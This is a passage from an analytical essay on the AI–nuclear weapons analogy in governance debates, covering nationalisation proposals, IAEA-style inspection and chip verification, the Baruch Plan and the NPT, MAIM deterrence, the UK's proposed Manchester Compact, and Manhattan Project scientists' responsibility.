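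Events since March have partly supported Thompson. The administration did turn to the rest of the industry, and in June Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) described the order as scaffolding for regulation that Trump had failed to make mandatory. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) explained that by October the government was running what amounted to a licensing system for AI models under a framework it had not published. Outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. This looks like a state taking control of a powerful technology, as Thompson expected, but without the legislation that Wiblin would have taken as a sign of serious concern.

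Critics mostly objected that these measures left too much to officials' discretion. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argued that the June order sidestepped ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Adam Thierer, of the libertarian R Street Institute, thought the administration's priorities had shifted towards "taking down Anthropic", in a remark reproduced in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warned that the government's power to sanction AI companies had few clear limits. If these critics are right, the wider rules do not resolve the objection that one company was singled out, because officials can still pick their targets.

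Thompson's two options had also not come true by late September. Anthropic had neither submitted nor collapsed. It had lost its military business, won one case, lost another, and was considering an appeal. This doesn't contradict his argument, because he was writing about AI that doesn't exist yet, but that also makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the argument.

### The president and the chief executive

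Gibbons published her essay four days after the appeals court ruled. She singles out three parts of the nuclear analogy that she thinks others have neglected: command and control, the comparison between nuclear safety and AI safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. She argues that studying them shows the need to "create space and time" for the government to deal with threats from advanced AI. The commission and Wright had used the same history to argue for hurrying.

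Her parallel between a president and chief executives such as Altman and Amodei concerns command and control. An aide follows the US president everywhere with the "football", a case used for ordering a nuclear launch, and the president carries the "biscuit", which proves his or her identity, so the president can order a launch from anywhere on Earth.

She notes that missiles could kill multitudes in half an hour, whereas a released model does its harm later, when somebody uses it, for example, to make a biological weapon or attack the systems that run a country's infrastructure. She quotes two other experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful capability for anyone to use and improve. A president chooses a missile's target, but a chief executive who releases a model doesn't know who the targets will be, or whether there will be any.

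A chief executive also answers to more people, including a board, the courts and, recently, officials with an unpublished licensing framework. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. These checks are weak, but they can allow several days to reconsider a decision, which a nuclear launch does not.

The parallel's most useful suggestion is that more than one person should make such dangerous decisions. On that principle, members of Congress have introduced a bill to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Polling suggests that most Americans are uncomfortable with the present system, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. Applied to AI, the same principle would prevent any executive from releasing a dangerous model without someone else's consent.

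The comparison also exposes a gap in Thompson's argument. He wanted Anthropic to leave decisions to Congress and the president, but Gruber noticed at the time that Congress was absent from the dispute. Without Congress, taking a decision away from Amodei means giving it to the president and his appointees. If the problem with a chief executive deciding is that he is one person, the same problem applies to the president, who has sole authority over nuclear weapons.

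### Nationalising the companies

If no private firm may own such a weapon, the government could buy or seize the AI companies. Some executives anticipated this. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Altman as saying in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells software to the military, warned more bluntly that Silicon Valley would bring nationalisation on itself if it planned to take everyone's office jobs and also refused to help the armed forces.

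In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) make that year's fullest case for public ownership, and it hardly depends on the comparison with nuclear weapons. They start from the companies' finances. Models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and Chinese and open competitors give away similar ones. If investors lose patience, they write, the government should take over both companies, run their research as national laboratories and treat their computing as a public utility, like water or electricity. America's national laboratories are partly a legacy of the Manhattan Project, so Schneier and Sanders borrow an institution from the nuclear age without claiming that AI is a weapon.

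Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, argues for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October 2026. The essay's subtitle calls AI a "weapon of mass destruction" that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". That term also covers chemical and biological weapons, so the comparison is looser than Amodei's.

Ackerman argues largely from the industry's own statements. A bill that Anthropic had drafted would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. He takes this to mean that the company thinks a model should be "permitted" to hurt up to 50 people. That is unfair, because setting a threshold for blocking a model doesn't permit all harm below it, but the number is still startling. He also quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who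 put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Ackerman finds it nihilistic to believe this and continue the work.

He then considers whether such forecasts are meant to inflate the companies' value before they sell shares to the public. He writes that outsiders can't tell whether the laboratories are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud, and that perhaps they are doing both. This is honest, but it weakens his comparison. Prosecution would be a better response to fraud than government ownership, and the government would gain little by buying a weapon that doesn't work. His stronger point is that the public can't see inside the companies and has no good reason to trust them. Compulsory inspection would partly fix that, and it would cost much less than buying them.

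Ackerman and Thompson share a premise but disagree about almost everything else. Thompson worried about a company too independent of the government, while Ackerman worries about a few rich men with power over everyone's jobs and freedom. Calls for public stakes in AI companies also crossed party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, had a bill to give the government equity in them, and Trump talked in June of a federal "partnership" with them. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Trump's supporters for backing federal ownership after years of calling Democrats socialists.

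State control also had a range of opponents. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer argued that every big technological revolution produces calls for central control or state ownership, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. That may be historically accurate, but it doesn't settle whether AI is an exception, and governments did keep nuclear weapons for themselves. In *Who should own AI?* (2026), Khanna responded to two economists who had proposed nationalising parts of the industry. He proposed that the state instead act as a referee and set up protected spaces where companies can test new tools.

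David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the strongest objection to Ackerman's argument. Fortune (2026) reported his warning that a government with direct ownership and control of AI could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and "mass surveil Americans". Anthropic had tried to rule out such surveillance in its contract, which it could do only because it was a separate company with the right to refuse. A nationalised laboratory would have no such contract, so Congress would have to write the limits into law before the government took over.

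## What did it imply about treaties and inspection?

A government can regulate, punish or buy AI companies on its own soil, but it has no such power over laboratories abroad. People who thought AI might be as dangerous as the bomb therefore looked at the agreements states had made about nuclear technology. Many chose the IAEA as their model, and "an IAEA for AI" became a familiar phrase in 2023.

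### "Something like an IAEA"

The best-known proposal came from the AI industry. On 22 May 2023, eight days before the extinction statement, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" to oversee projects building superintelligence, by which they meant future systems far more capable than even AGI.

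This authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether they met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely a company deployed a model and set rules for keeping it secure. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. The three also suggested that the leading projects might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year.

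They wanted no licences or audits for models below the threshold, and they thought existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies. The proposal would therefore not have restricted anything OpenAI was then selling. That was convenient for the company, but someone sincerely worried about much stronger systems would also propose it.

The post rejects the idea of stopping superintelligence altogether, partly because that would require "something like a global surveillance regime". But an agency that had to find every project in the world above a threshold would also need a lot of surveillance.

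António Guterres, who also favoured an AI version of the IAEA, pointed out in June 2023 that only UN member states could create one. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it, neither of which carries out inspections.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn criticized Demis Hassabis's appeal to the same model in AI Frontiers. They think that putting AI in a nuclear framework "inflates expectations" and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. But rules for hospitals or airlines would not apply to a laboratory that had built something dangerous and not yet sold it, which was the case that worried OpenAI's leaders.

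### What would the inspectors count?

IAEA inspections check a country's accounts of its nuclear material. A country that has joined the NPT without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors visit the sites, measure the material, check the records, and leave seals and cameras so they can tell whether anything has moved. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", about enough for a country's first bomb.

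If a country breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The agency can't impose sanctions itself, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a response.

Undeclared material is much harder to monitor. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the agency was checking its declared sites. Many countries have since agreed to give inspectors wider access. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb three years later.

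An AI agency would first need something to count, and researchers usually suggest advanced computer chips. Hatz summarises the case made by Girish Sastry and colleagues that governments can track chips more easily than data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues also describe limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips aren't radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and once somebody releases a trained model, other people can copy it without owning the chips that trained it.

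Counting chips would also not show how people were using them. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. Its partners may use light-water reactors, the ordinary kind in power stations, but agree not to enrich uranium. AI has no equivalent peaceful "mode", because a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Inspectors would therefore have to test what each model could do, and retest it whenever the company changed it.

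Some specialists are more hopeful. According to Hatz, a 2023 study of nuclear verification by Mauricio Baker found that the problems could become as manageable for AI as they were for nuclear weapons. States would have to concentrate on hardware and develop the methods well in advance. Panda's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) also recommends starting the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and calls definitions "really annoying (and critical)". For example, an agency can't check for training runs above a threshold until governments agree on what counts as one training run.

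Even countries that agree on what to inspect may disagree about how often. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to how many inspections each could carry out on the other's territory every year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's borders, and both went on testing underground. An AI treaty might end up the same way, covering only what governments can already observe.

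### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, a more ambitious plan than inspection alone. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the proposal developed and considers what AI policymakers might learn from it.

The Baruch Plan began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department. They believed inspecting national programmes would never be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving individual countries with research and power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain too great an advantage if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement under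 the report would have depended on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, made it much tougher. In his opening speech, he told delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters. His version would also have returned mining and refining to private industry.

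The order of the steps caused as much trouble as the punishments. The Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and other resources first, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The United States could therefore learn how far behind the Soviets were and then abandon the plan. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only "two cards", their scientific progress and their raw materials, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

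The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a plan that put disarmament first. States would destroy all atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. Historians believe the Soviet Union proposed this as propaganda and did not expect the United States to accept. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to end it.

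Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. Stalin had already decided to build a weapon, and many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years, though the Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw mixed lessons for AI. The history shows that governments will seriously consider radical proposals when a new technology frightens them enough, but also that support can be cynical or short-lived and that secrecy can get in the way. They caution that this was a single episode and that AI differs from nuclear technology in several respects. One difference is especially discouraging for treaties. Once a country can strike back after any nuclear attack, further weapons add little to its security, but there is no obvious point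 at which better AI stops being useful. Rivals in AI may therefore never reach a point where they have enough to negotiate safely.

*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, also takes the failure of the Baruch Plan as a lesson about countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It argues that the power they would give up under arms control is "largely symbolic". This doesn't fit the Soviet case, where inspectors could have learned the location of every mine and laboratory. An AI treaty that opened China's data centres to foreigners before American companies had to give anything up would have the same flaw as the Baruch Plan.

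### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty did better

The NPT required much less of the superpowers, because it let them keep their weapons. Both also feared that the bomb would spread. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, with many others following as it became cheaper. The United States and the Soviet Union formed a tacit partnership to prevent this, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

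The treaty has been a partial success. Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built a bomb. China, India, Israel and South Africa did, though South Africa later dismantled its weapons.

A 2025 report for the research organisation RAND by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues contrasts the Baruch Plan with the NPT. As Hatz summarises it, the plan failed because the Soviets feared American dominance, whereas the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that a country's rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in that country's lead. They think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI competition stable and what they would gain from restraint.

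If they are right, American policy in late 2026 was poorly suited to getting an agreement. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in Pakistan's Express Tribune, argued that arms control has succeeded only between equals, and that Washington wanted a two-year lead before it talked to Beijing. To Beijing, that would look rather like Baruch's offer.

Mahmood's rule fits the relationship between the superpowers better than it fits the NPT as a whole. Two roughly equal powers reached an agreement and then persuaded much weaker countries to accept permanent inequality. Hatz notes that similar criticism applies to plans for a club of advanced countries to control the supply of AI chips.

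An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. It argues that China would sign an AI agreement and cheat, as it says the Soviet Union did on nuclear arms control, and would catch up while the United States obeyed the rules. This is a strong objection to an agreement that relies on trust. It is weaker against one with good inspections, so its strength depends largely on whether anyone can make AI inspections work.

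The nuclear treaty system was also weak by then. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the May conference deadlocked over Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 reviews had each broken down over a single regional issue too. Perry World House thinks the superpowers' old treaty system would be hard to rebuild with three nuclear "peers". It considers limited agreements about AI in nuclear forces more promising.

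### Threats instead of treaties

Rivals that won't agree to limits might still hold back out of fear of each other. Dan Hendrycks, who had helped organise the extinction statement, proposed this in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI company Scale AI. They called it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

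Under MAIM, a country that tried to dominate others by building superintelligence would expect those countries to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could eventually bomb its data centres. Because every country's data centres are vulnerable, no government would think it worth trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also proposed keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and making the United States more competitive.

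Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. Under MAIM, governments would instead threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, which is more like Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor in 1981. They would have to recognise that the project was close to a dangerous threshold, and they may not be able to. From outside, a data centre training a superintelligence could look much like one running an ordinary chatbot, and the decisive advance might be a better algorithm, which doesn't require a new building.

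Nuclear history gives little reason for confidence here. The Soviet test of 1949 surprised most American intelligence officials, even though a bomb programme needs mines, reactors and factories. A government that fails to notice a rival crossing the threshold would act too late, and one that wrongly thinks a rival has crossed it could start a needless war. Panda advises that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, but a government with no inspectors in its rival's laboratories has little besides worst-case assumptions to rely on.

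Hatz also describes an earlier proposal that conflicts with MAIM. In 2022 Seth Baum and colleagues suggested that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure. If those threats worked, nobody would dare to sabotage a data centre, and MAIM would no longer work as a deterrent. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps also starts from the nuclear age but argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable.

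### Vienna, Rome and Manchester

In April 2024 Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons that this was the "Oppenheimer moment of our generation". He was urging governments to regulate machines that can choose and attack targets without human control. He wanted diplomats, rather than scientists, to act, and his warning concerned only this kind of weapon, not AI in general.

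Arms control is better suited to that narrower problem. Hatz found that researchers who propose AI arms control often focus on specific, well-defined capabilities, since broad bans are hard to verify. But Oppenheimer is a discouraging example for a diplomat to choose, because governments never adopted the international control he wanted and the arms race went ahead.

New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman used nuclear arms control as a more hopeful precedent. In 2025 he argued that US-Chinese cooperation on controlling AI would be as important to the world's stability as US-Soviet nuclear arms control had been since the 1970s. His comparison leaves out the failure of 1946 and starts when the superpowers were roughly equal.

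Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) reported in *AI for peace* that an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026, warned of an "AI-nuke nexus" and urged world leaders to halt the AI and nuclear arms races. The assembly combined the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons with a separate subject, the use of AI in nuclear forces. The two races would need different agreements. For instance, a treaty that kept AI out of launch decisions would not slow the development of more powerful AI.

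The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, managed without the comparison. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain was about to take over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and he wanted its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

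- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not mention nuclear weapons, the IAEA or Oppenheimer. Burnham didn't mention them either when he explained the four principles to the committee, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He spoke instead of a "line in the sand", a "tipping point" and "guardrails", a word he credited to Donald Trump.

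Headline writers generally followed Burnham. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) also put guardrails in its headline, and Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quoted the "dangerous tipping point". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) led with the loss of control, while Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, led with a question. None of these headlines compared AI with the bomb, although the comparison would have been easy to make when a prime minister was warning of disaster and asking for an international agreement. Burnham hadn't made the comparison himself, which supports the view that reporters mostly take it from their sources.

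Burnham's plan still includes a form of inspection. He told the committee that the independent experts might be embedded within AI laboratories. American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants in much the same way, but proposing inspections of AI without mentioning nuclear technology avoids an argument about whether AI is like uranium. Getting rivals to agree would still be a problem. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) writes that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

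### Forty-three studies

Hatz defends the comparison most carefully. She searched two academic databases, a collection of preprints and the open web for English-language work on AI, using terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA". She kept work that was mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, then checked its reference lists for more.

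She excluded work that discussed the comparison without properly examining a nuclear case or theory. She also excluded arguments for extending existing treaties to particular military uses of AI. The table gives one lesson from each of her four areas.

| Problem area | What researchers studied | A lesson they drew for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early years of a transformative technology | Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project | Don't leave safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because secrets will leak and rivals will be close behind |
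| International security | Nuclear arms races, combined with races for patents | Spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages people to deploy immature systems sooner |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Inspect physical things such as chips, because software is hard to check |
| Domestic safety regulation | Rules for nuclear power | Make developers show that risks are below an agreed level |

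The studies of domestic regulation were the most optimistic, perhaps because a national regulator can act without a rival country's consent. Most studies that discussed the IAEA stressed its limitations as well as its uses. Many researchers thought copying any single international institution would be a mistake, and several wanted to combine features of different ones.

Hatz argues that much of the value of comparing AI with nuclear technology doesn't depend on the two being closely similar. This is a reply to critics' usual objection that they are too different for the comparison to be useful. Researchers can adapt concepts such as deterrence and stability, and use them to describe the differences precisely. They can also take warnings from cases such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. The comparison makes ambitious options easier to discuss, because the United States once seriously proposed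 handing its most powerful technology to an international authority. It is also useful to find out why a particular nuclear policy would not work for AI.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a list of differences is enough to dismiss the comparison. But it also makes the comparison hard to fault, because even a policy that doesn't transfer to AI counts as a lesson. A stricter test would be whether researchers learned something from the nuclear case that they could not easily have learned by studying AI alone. The trouble over the order of steps in the Baruch Plan probably passes this test. The observation that software is harder to inspect than uranium doesn't, because researchers could have worked that out without the history of the IAEA.

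Hatz chose only studies that use the nuclear comparison, so the 43 studies also can't show whether another comparison would have worked better. An earlier report for RAND, by Michael Vermeer, is more helpful on that question because it examines nuclear technology alongside the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It distinguishes governing physical things from governing things people can copy.

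Familiarity can also influence which comparisons researchers use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) openly puts clarity ahead of a more precise set of analogies. It uses nuclear arms control partly because people in AI already have intuitions about deterrence, and it argues that adding other models would fragment the case. That is reasonable for a short paper with a specific aim, and an editor could give much the same reason for illustrating an article with a mushroom cloud.

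### Does this defence cover a headline?

In a 2023 post, OpenAI's leaders referred to nuclear technology for two limited purposes. They cited nuclear energy as a technology with which people can't just wait for a disaster and then react. They also proposed "something like" an IAEA, which left room for an agency that worked differently.

AI Business' headline *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* could mean that superintelligence is powerful, deadly, useful or expensive. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders had suggested the IAEA as a "blueprint", which implies a much closer copy than they had proposed. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* was more accurate, and the article quoted the full list of powers the proposed agency would have.

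None of these headlines gives the reader a concept like deterrence or any warning about what went wrong with nuclear control. Someone who sees "nuclear watchdog" will probably think of an agency that works, not of Iraq or North Korea. But a headline can make an ambitious option, such as international inspections of software companies, seem more realistic to a reader who had never considered it, and Hatz counts that as a legitimate use of the comparison.

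Her defence doesn't extend much further. She excluded scholarly work that drew on the comparison without examining a nuclear case, and almost every headline would be excluded on the same grounds. An article can meet her standard in a few sentences by explaining what the IAEA inspects and why AI would be harder to check. The Guardian came close in 2023 by opening its report with Nolan's doubt about nuclear-style control.

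## What did it imply about the responsibility of scientists?

The comparison with Oppenheimer implies that the people who build AI, and not only governments, have responsibilities, but writers disagree about what these are. Some conclude from his life that scientists should hold back when their work becomes dangerous, or at least speak up. Alex Karp of Palantir, by contrast, concludes that they should build weapons.

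### Karp's case for building

Karp (2023) made this argument in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, which the New York Times published on 25 July, four days after Nolan's film opened. He concedes that even the people who build language models don't know how they work, and that fears about developing them further are "not unjustified". He wants rules and technical barriers to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control.

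But Karp calls a halt "misguided" because America's adversaries would not join it. He argues that a democracy must be able to use force if it is to negotiate with its enemies, and he expects that ability to depend on software this century.

In his view, the irresponsible people are engineers who refuse military work. He mentions the Google employees who protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018, before the company decided not to renew it, and the Microsoft employees who objected to an army contract a year later. He complains that many such engineers will write software to place ads on social media but not for the Marines, although they owe their fortunes to the country the Marines defend.

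Karp is right that refusing to work on military AI has consequences too. If other armies will use AI anyway, an engineer who refuses may be helping them. But the argument depends on knowing what the adversary is doing, which makes the Manhattan Project an awkward precedent. Its scientists were trying to build a bomb before Germany did, but late in 1944 an American intelligence team found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, according to The New York Review of Books. China does have a large AI industry, so the parallel doesn't refute Karp, but it is a good reason to check regularly what a rival is doing.

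Karp also has a commercial interest in his argument. He discloses that armed forces use Palantir's software to select targets, and says the interests of his company and his country are "fundamentally aligned". Palantir hosts a reprint of the essay on its website. The day after the essay appeared, Meyer responded in Fortune that there were "many reasons to be cautious" (*Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, 2023). The Nation (2025) described Karp as a strong supporter of a new global arms race in technology.

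The essay's account of Oppenheimer has a large gap. Karp says that Oppenheimer lost his security clearance soon after testifying to a government panel, but not why the government was questioning him. In October 1949 a committee that Oppenheimer chaired had advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces an exchange from the 1954 hearing about a statement he had signed, saying the bomb "should never be produced". Asked whether the statement opposed only a crash programme, he replied, "No. It opposed the program."

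The government ended the career of Oppenheimer, its most famous weapons scientist, after he had advised against a weapon. Engineers considering the closer partnership with the state that Karp recommends would surely want to know that. At the time, the council of the American Physical Society warned that advisers who feared such treatment might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded in 1954.

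### "Technically sweet"

Karp quotes Oppenheimer as saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. Karp takes this as a sign of "a bias toward action and inquiry".

Geoffrey Hinton used the same remark very differently when he left Google in 2023. He told the New York Times that he used to paraphrase it when asked how he could work on potentially dangerous technology, and the newspaper added that he no longer did. Hinton said that part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Calling it an excuse suggests that it didn't console him much. He later wrote that Google had acted very responsibly, and that he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company.

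Oppenheimer made the remark at the 1954 hearing, while explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. His committee opposed the bomb in 1949, when nobody had a design that worked, but by 1951 there was a promising one. In the hearing transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (ed. Polenberg, 2002), he calls the new programme "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He told the panel he couldn't imagine the committee's report having had the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they learned by 1951.

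In context, the remark describes how an elegant design overcame partly moral objections, which is more troubling than a slogan about curiosity. It also poorly summarizes what Oppenheimer did, because his committee argued about whether to build the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how.

### The Oppenheimer of June 1945

People who see Oppenheimer as an example of restraint are usually thinking of his conduct after the war. He said in 1947 that physicists had "known sin", and he worked for international control of atomic energy. His record before Hiroshima supports this view much less.

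On 16 June 1945 Oppenheimer signed a short memorandum for a panel of four scientists advising the government. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. But the panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems that atomic power would raise.

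Edward Teller recalled that Oppenheimer used much the same argument a few weeks later to persuade him not to circulate a petition about the bomb at Los Alamos. According to Teller, Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes Teller saying he was ashamed that he gave in. Teller testified against Oppenheimer in 1954, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his account is consistent with the memorandum.

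Hans Bethe said at the hearing that he and his colleagues began thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan. Oppenheimer is therefore a better example of a scientist who regretted his work than of one who held back from it. Some of Oppenheimer's colleagues raised the moral questions earlier, but newspapers mention them much less often than him.

### Szilard, Meitner, Rotblat and Franck

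The mathematician Y Cooper, who studies how deep learning, the method behind most current AI, works, went looking for a better example. Cooper was worried about the social effects of this research, and the physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf suggested looking to Oppenheimer's life for guidance. After reading three biographies, Cooper was sure only of not wanting a life like his.

Cooper tells this story in *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, a Scientific American article prompted by the 2024 awards. Hinton shared the physics prize that year and Demis Hassabis shared the chemistry prize, both for work related to AI. The peace prize went to Nihon Hidankyo, which represents survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Cooper wonders whether the Nobel committee will one day give a peace prize to the people who clean up after AI.

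Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. When the discovery of fission made it look practical, he asked physicists in America and France to keep their results secret from Germany. The French team published anyway. Szilard then took nearly the opposite course and drafted the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to act quickly on atomic research. Karp ends his essay with this letter as a model for AI, but leaves out Szilard's 1945 petition urging President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender.

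Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission, refused an invitation to join the Manhattan Project, although she was Jewish and had escaped from Nazi Germany. "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" she said. Cooper uses her to show that scientists don't always pursue whatever is "technically sweet". The project succeeded without her, and her nephew Otto Frisch went to Los Alamos.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had no large bomb project. Cooper says he was the only scientist who left the project even when the Nazi threat had ended. Security officials accused him of spying, and *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of his later work, reports that his belongings mysteriously disappeared on the train home. The New York Review of Books reports that officials threatened to arrest him if he told colleagues why he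 was leaving, so he agreed to say he wanted to be nearer his family.

Historian Alex Wellerstein cautions that Rotblat's departure is more complicated than the usual story of a man acting on strong ethical convictions. In *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) also notes that the story was apparently not public until Rotblat published an article about it in 1985, so it can't have influenced the public debate of 1945. Rotblat had more influence later through the Pugwash Conferences, meetings of scientists that he helped found in 1957 and that worked against the spread of nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

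James Franck, a German refugee who had won the Nobel Prize in physics, stayed on the project and tried to change its direction. He chaired a seven-member committee at its Chicago laboratory that included Szilard. On 11 June, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that scientists could once disclaim responsibility for how people used their discoveries, but could no longer do so because nuclear power was too dangerous. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

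The 1945 Franck Report opposed a surprise nuclear attack on Japan for strategic as well as moral reasons. It argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, and that a surprise attack would make other countries distrust any American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons. It estimated that other countries might take three or four years to overcome America's lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

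Franck's committee, like Oppenheimer's panel, said it had no authority on national policy. But its members thought they had a duty to speak because they knew of a danger that the public did not. Franck took the report to Washington for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, who may never have seen it. Army censors inked out some of its sentences.

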